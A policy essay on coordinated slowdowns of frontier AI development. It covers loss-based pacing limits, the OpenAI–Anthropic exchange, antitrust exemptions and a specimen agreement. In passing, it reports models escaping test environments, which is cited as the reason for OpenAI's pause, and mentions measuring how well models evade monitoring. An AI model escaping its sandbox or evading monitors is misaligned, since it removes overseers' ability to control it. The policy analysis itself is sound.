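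The amount of computing used to train a model is also becoming a poor guide to its abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. California's SB 53 uses that number as its threshold for a frontier model, so a cap at that level would have missed most of them. Anthropic still expects computing power to be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but an inspector who watched only for very large training runs could miss a company that kept finding ways to train with less computing.

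### What Amodei wants in law and what Anthropic does alone

In his November essay, Amodei outlined possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Only the last two would directly control speed. He still considers a pause, as opposed to pacing, "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

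Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei promised in September. This is the clearest step it has taken on its own. Amodei says the company has taken other actions that amount to "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework", and that it hopes to formalize them over time. Until it does, it can abandon them without breaking any rule. The evaluators are better evidence of its intentions because they have already started work.

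Amodei has also changed how he describes the part of his plan that depends on others. In September, the second step was for developers to agree on limits to the rate of progress. In November, he summarized that step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace, and put the speed limits in his outline for a law. The lawsuit may have influenced him, since asking Congress for speed limits is legally much safer than asking competitors. He could also have made the change because he thought voluntary limits wouldn't hold.

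The essay doesn't fully explain why Anthropic released a record-breaking model that same month. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz responds that if Anthropic could improve industry practice without leading, it could have let a rival set the record and still kept some of its influence.

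### OpenAI proposes a limit with a number

On 22 November Pachocki published a possible unit for measuring a slowdown, which the September statements had lacked. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, identifies the unit as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. The more probability it gives to the fragments that actually come next, the lower its perplexity. If it gave each correct fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here would be 0.69.

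Developers measure loss after pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing working code. OpenAI has tracked the loss of its models since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has measured it on internal code kept out of the training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the models that began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In perplexity, it fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

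Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each developer cross a limit only once it was good enough at understanding and monitoring what its models do. Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) also records praise from two people at METR. One of them thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much recent progress comes from using chips more efficiently.

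The same post gives reasons for caution. The score depends on how a model divides text into fragments, and OpenAI changed its method partway through the series. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested the models on a small amount of text. Loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, over almost three years, though OpenAI's models improved greatly in other ways. It then fell sharply by GPT-6.2, and the next internal model already had a lower loss, so OpenAI still had a better model in late November, whatever it meant by pacing.

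Altman and Brockman turned the idea into company policy on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praises commercial competition for driving progress and giving people choice, and calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

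The companies left out most of what an enforceable agreement would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Those gaps would make either a cartel or a safety pact hard to enforce. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki was still pressing for an agreement, saying, "We must establish a stopping point."

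### Anthropic's objection

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three reasons why loss alone would be a poor limit.

First, it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

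| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between the last two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Second, a developer could easily cheat by adjusting how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

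Kaplan would also track how capable models are once fully trained, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. He connected these measures to Amodei's idea that a company should wait for a while after finishing a new model before using its frontier-advancing internal models to develop stronger AI. He also wants evaluators inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay mentions.

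The table alone makes his first objection convincing. But Pachocki had proposed using loss along with other measurements, so the two scientists disagree less than their argument over which measure to use suggests.

The dispute makes it unlikely that the companies had already agreed on a numerical limit. If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in September on how much to slow, their chief scientists would have had little reason to argue in December about what to measure. The pacing proposals are also harder to dismiss as vague talk now that the two companies are discussing a particular measure and responding to each other's data. Pachocki admitted that his figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", and Kaplan said he was "responding in kind".

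Publishing the figures also helps outside researchers, and for now the two curves would be little help in detecting cheating. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can tell from the scores which company is ahead. A common test would make the limits more useful for safety, but it would also let the companies check whether their rivals were holding back.

Neither company seems to have simply chosen the measure that suits it. OpenAI proposed to limit loss just after its own loss had dropped sharply. Kaplan wants to count gains from reinforcement learning, in which Anthropic invests heavily, and how much AI speeds up AI research, which is central to Anthropic's business plan. Each measure might still hurt the other company more, but that is a guess without comparable figures.

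### What the companies promised the White House

On 29 September several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Altman says the labs also agreed under it to set safety standards and best practices, and he thinks a discussion of perplexity could help them do so.

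The companies received deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

These commitments cover inspection, so a company could meet all of them while training at full speed. They are also voluntary, and none was due yet when the companies agreed to them. But they weaken the suspicion that the large developers wanted safety rules only to win an antitrust exemption, since the companies accepted auditors without an exemption. The value of the commitments depends largely on whom the companies hire and whether the auditors can publish what they find.

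### The evidence, test by test

The next table applies the tests for telling the explanations apart to what was public by early December.

| Test | Evidence found | Explanation it favors | How strongly | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What slowed | OpenAI's most advanced training, for about six weeks; releases continued | Safety or separate self-interest | Strongly for the pauses, weakly for anything else | Training schedules at all four companies |
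| What started it | Two escapes from test environments | Safety or separate self-interest | Strongly for the pauses | Whether OpenAI would have stopped if nobody had found out |
| What ended it | Tighter security and a ban on internet access | Safety, or the end of OpenAI's own problem | Weakly | A published standard for restarting |
| Cost borne alone | OpenAI reports a competitive cost; Anthropic admitted evaluators | Safety | Weakly to moderately | What the companies had planned and how much revenue they lost |
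| Freed chips and staff | OpenAI moved resources to safety while short of chips for customers | None clearly | Very weakly | Use of chips and staff before and after |
| Release dates | Two versions of Astra within about eleven weeks; a record from Anthropic | Ordinary competition | Moderately, against a pact on releases | When each company finished training its models |
| Prices | Anthropic's cuts and discounts in the third quarter | Ordinary competition | Weakly, because most of that quarter came before the essay | Prices and running costs since September |
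| Newcomers and open models | Proposals for testing, but no common rule | None | Not at all | The terms of any rule, and who could afford to comply |
| Response to a faster rival | GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 within about a week | Ordinary competition | Weakly, since both were probably well under way | Price cuts or threats aimed at one company |
| New safety research | No clear case of a finding that changed anyone's pace | None | Not at all | A result from outside the companies that makes the danger look smaller or greater |
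| Outside checks | METR's unflattering but redacted verdict; auditors due by 31 December | Safety | Weakly to moderately | The evidence behind the verdict, and the auditors' powers |
| Contact between rivals | Weeks of joint work before mid-September; public exchange of loss curves | Some coordination, for either purpose | Moderately | Records of what the companies discussed |
| Internal documents | None public | None | Not at all | Forecasts, instructions to staff and conditions for restarting |

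The first three rows all concern OpenAI's pauses, so they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence for safety. The rows on releases and faster rivals also overlap, because both depend on the same November models. Fast releases count against collusion, but they count just as much against the idea that the companies had coordinated a meaningful slowdown for safety, unless the slowdown's effects had yet to reach customers.

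Prices could provide evidence sooner than capabilities, because a company can change them in a day. An economist could apply the price test to the months since September without waiting for a new generation of models.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and SpaceXAI endorsed pacing on the same day as OpenAI, but there is almost no public record of their training since then. This gap is serious because a slowdown at two companies would mean something quite different if the other two had sped up.

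## How could a safety agreement be kept from sheltering a cartel?

Any legal change that lets AI companies slow down together for safety will also make it easier for them to do so for profit. A good arrangement therefore needs someone outside the companies to decide whether a slowdown is justified, or at least to check that it goes no further than the danger requires. The available options differ widely on both points.

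### The argument over an exemption

In September Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Anthropic had made a more modest request in 2024, when it told a federal agency that regulators should issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination current law permits, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI could begin without an exemption. The two men may have had different work in mind. Companies can already test one another's models with little legal risk, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 with released models, but agreeing on how fast to train is far riskier.

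Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that fear of a lawsuit deters companies even from joint safety work that a court would probably allow. For a coordinated pause, the hardest case, he wants a narrow new mechanism with conditions that keep it from becoming "cover for ordinary collusion". Hanley and Rao oppose an exemption and think the companies can hold safety talks under a different structure until the federal government takes the lead. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the debate over a waiver.

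On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published answers from antitrust experts it didn't name. Of the seven it quoted, two rejected an exemption outright, four preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, and one was open to either. Of the two who rejected an exemption, one suggested a standard-setting body instead, and the other wanted regulation, arguing that the developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe. A third expert warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

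The guidance the panel preferred would work better for joint testing than for an agreement to slow training. Agencies can use guidance to tell companies what they will do, but customers can still sue, as they did in *Buist*. One panelist also thought the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. If so, the agencies couldn't honestly promise that a slowdown was lawful because it made people safer.

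### The exemption already before Congress

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption before Amodei asked for one. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These include AI helping to build weapons, escaping human control, or improving itself in ways that make either more likely. The companies would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they meant to reduce and how far the restriction would go.

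Google welcomed the bill as "clear rules of the road" in a statement released by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Senators had at one point secured a narrow AI antitrust exemption in that year's defense policy bill, according to Gold (2026).

The proposed exemption grew over time. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute, which later backed the Senate bill, drafted a version that protected only exchanges of information and assistance. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) added exchanges made to coordinate a delay. A month later, the Senate bill extended protection to agreements to delay.

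The Senate bill also has weaker government oversight than Latta's. He would have required companies to notify both antitrust agencies, and either agency could have ended the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. Under the Senate bill, companies notify only the Justice Department. If they can prove their purpose, the government can stop them only by showing that the slowdown would probably increase security risks overall, not by showing that customers are losing too much.

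The companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their action served another purpose. This test depends on motive, which is hard to prove. For example, a company might sincerely fear an accident and also expect a slowdown to save it $1.5 billion a quarter. One judge might treat the savings as a side effect and another as a second purpose. Companies that carefully documented their fears and said little about money would have the best chance of winning.

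The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization among the conduct the bill would not protect. In the bill itself, however, those exclusions apply only to exchanges of information, not to agreements to delay. A plain price-fixing pact would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, so the gap matters more for boycotts. For example, several cloud providers might agree to limit the deployment of a newcomer's models and cite a security risk.

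The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret, so customers might not know about a slowdown. The bill has no expiry date and doesn't require anyone outside the companies to check that they follow the restriction they described.

The Defense Production Act provides a model with tighter controls. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let competing suppliers coordinate on medical equipment. Under the rules in force then, the attorney general had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, federal officials attended the meetings, and an agreement expired after five years unless the government renewed it.

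### Six routes compared

The table uses the Senate bill as its example of a waiver.

| Route | Who decides | Who checks | Legal protection | How a cartel could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The companies, after notifying the Justice Department | A court, if somebody sues | A full defense if they prove their purpose | Cite a real danger to justify a longer slowdown than it requires |
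| Review letter or advisory opinion | The Justice Department or the FTC | The agency, relying mostly on what the companies tell it | Some assurance that the agency won't sue | Describe a narrow plan and agree on more in private |
| Standard-setting body | The body's members | The body or outside testers | Rule of reason and ordinary damages for the body, but not for its members | Pack the vote, or choose a standard that rivals can't meet |
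| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies | A court, if somebody sues | Rule of reason and ordinary damages for joint research, but not for limits on output | Discuss speed at research meetings |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor, using criteria the companies have accepted | The auditor | None guaranteed | Have the auditor carry messages and report cheats |
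| Statute that orders a slowdown | Congress and a regulator | The regulator | Complete, for whatever the law requires | Lobby for rules that hurt rivals more |

A company that wants a review letter describes its plan to the Justice Department, which can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, reply that it might, or decline to say. The department publishes its letters, so rivals and customers can read what it has allowed. FTC advisory opinions work similarly. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that both often take months, which is too slow for an emergency. But speed depends partly on priorities. Early in the pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

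Politics is a larger obstacle. The Trump administration has attacked the idea of an exemption, so the Justice Department may not be eager to approve a slowdown.

The agencies could also issue general guidelines. Their 2000 guidelines included "safety zones" for research collaborations when at least three independent rivals were doing comparable research. An agreement among all four leading American developers would probably leave too few such rivals to qualify. Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented when the agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, so he may be open to new ones even though he is suspicious of an exemption.

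By June 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead reports that several commenters asked the agencies to protect joint work on AI safety. The Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance in mid-November, which suggests the inquiry hadn't yet settled the question.

### Research ventures, standards and auditors

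The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research and testing if the companies notify the government. A court then applies the rule of reason, and a losing company pays for the harm once instead of three times. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so a slowdown wouldn't qualify for the lower damages. If it did, the companies in the earlier example, whose slowdown cost subscribers $360 million, would save $720 million. Felstead proposes an exception for specific dangers, with a time limit and a transparent, reviewable process. These conditions would make the exception harder to abuse than the Senate bill.

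An open standards body would be the safest place to agree on tests that each model must pass. Developers already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but it is not open enough for this. According to Just Security, its members include no start-ups or smaller companies. SpaceXAI, one of the four leading American developers, is not a member either, and an agreement that excluded it would also be easy to undercut.

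In Alaga and Schuett's auditor scheme, each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor and pauses if any participant's model fails testing. Separate contracts don't remove the legal problem, since the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* also dealt separately with one cinema manager and were still found to have conspired. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests that an independent auditor with objective tests would improve the companies' chances of being judged under the rule of reason. The companies could reduce the risk further if each promised to pause only when its *own* model failed. Rivals could then read the published result and decide for themselves whether to pause, but the developer whose model failed might pause alone.

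A statute would solve that problem by binding everyone. Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The companies' sincerity wouldn't matter, since the regulator would make them slow down either way. The main danger is that the companies would influence the rules, so Congress would have to watch for thresholds that cover every model except those of the companies that proposed them.

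### What nuclear operators and chemical makers achieved

American nuclear utilities tried to police themselves after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of the year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades each of their nuclear plants. The institute doesn't publish its grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argued that this pressure worked because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

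Pressure from other executives wasn't always enough. The institute had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a report condemning the company's management, and the top executives left. Rees concluded that the institute depended on the regulator's power to close a plant. Insurance also helped, because poor grades could raise a utility's premiums.

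American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. New owners, stricter regulation and experience all contributed, so the increase wasn't all due to the institute. Still, a cartel restricting output would have lowered that percentage. But most utilities were then local monopolies whose rates the government set, so they had little competition to suppress and could share nearly everything about running a plant without much risk to customers. AI developers compete directly, so the nuclear example is better evidence that inspections by rivals can improve safety than that such inspections can avoid harming competition.

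Chemical companies did worse. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a program of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, adjusting for how toxic the chemicals were and for each plant's size and industry. They found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than nonmembers.

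King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, which let companies benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than they would have outside the program. Companies chose whether to join, so members might have differed from nonmembers in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, neither study found evidence that Responsible Care made its members cleaner in those years.

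A similar AI agreement could slow competition without making anyone safer, and an antitrust exemption would still protect it. The nuclear institute had inspectors, backed by a regulator that could punish bad plants. Anthropic has begun letting evaluators in, but no one with comparable power backs them, which was Karpf's objection to Amodei's plan.

### A specimen agreement

Congress could make an exemption depend on what the companies do rather than their motives, because a judge can determine whether they exchanged price lists much more easily than whether they signed out of fear or for profit. The following agreement has six clauses, each meant to prevent a particular abuse.

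| Clause | Abuse it prevents | What it costs in effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Published trigger.** The slowdown starts only when an outside evaluator reports that a member's model has crossed a danger threshold published in advance. | Inventing a danger when competition becomes expensive | It misses dangers nobody listed, and developers may stop just short of the threshold |
| **Limits on capability only.** Members slow training that improves listed dangerous skills. They remain free to set prices, hire, and release any model that passes its tests. | Using safety to justify higher prices or late releases | Harmless and dangerous skills often come from the same training run, so some danger will slip through |
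| **No exchange of prices or product plans.** Members send training records only to the evaluator. | Coordinating on everything else | Members learn less about one another and learn it later |
| **Outside verification.** The evaluator publishes whether each member has complied, and cheats pay a fine to the government. | Slowing in name only, or punishing a rival for competing on price | Inspectors can miss secret work, and access increases the risk of leaks |
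| **Open entry.** Any developer can join on the same terms, and members may not refuse to deal with those that stay out. | Shutting out newcomers | Outsiders can catch up, and a larger group is harder to hold together |
| **Expiry.** The agreement ends after six months unless a government body renews it on fresh evidence, or sooner if safeguards pass a published test. | Continuing a profitable slowdown after the danger has passed | Members may prepare to race as the deadline approaches |

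The second clause could make the slowdown unprofitable, as in the earlier example of a research truce between firms that still competed on price. That would discourage companies that only wanted money, but also those with a real but weak fear of an accident. Chips freed from training might help pay for the slowdown, but a company would have to use them to compete for customers, which it couldn't do if it had secretly promised its rivals not to.

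Members wouldn't need to see one another's training schedules if they trusted the evaluator. In the safety game described earlier, a company goes slow only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. Suppose it is 60% sure before the inspection, and the evaluator catches 80% of cheats without ever accusing an honest company. A clean report would then raise its confidence to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 88%.

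If an evaluator caught only half of the cheats, the company would be at exactly 75%, no better off going slow than going fast. So a simple published verdict could be enough if inspectors usually catch cheating. The fine goes to the government because rivals would have a reason to accuse one another if they collected it.

Letting new developers enter the market freely creates the most serious problem for safety. A developer could catch up with the slowed members and then decline to join when it reached the danger threshold, and a voluntary agreement couldn't stop it. Keeping newcomers out would protect the slowdown better, but it would also shield the members from competition, which is what a cartel wants. Only a law covering every developer above the threshold could avoid this choice, and even that law wouldn't bind developers abroad.

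The expiry date makes collusion less stable, but it also weakens honest restraint. Suppose the agreement has a 20% chance of lapsing in each period. The discount factor needed to prevent cheating then rises from 0.5 to 0.63 in the two-company collusion game, and from 0.4 to 0.5 in the safety game when companies take half of the harm into account. Companies could still cooperate on safety, but they would have to care more about the future. An announced final date with no chance of renewal would remove the threat of later punishment. The government body should therefore decide on renewal from new test results each time, even though this would leave companies less certain when planning their research.
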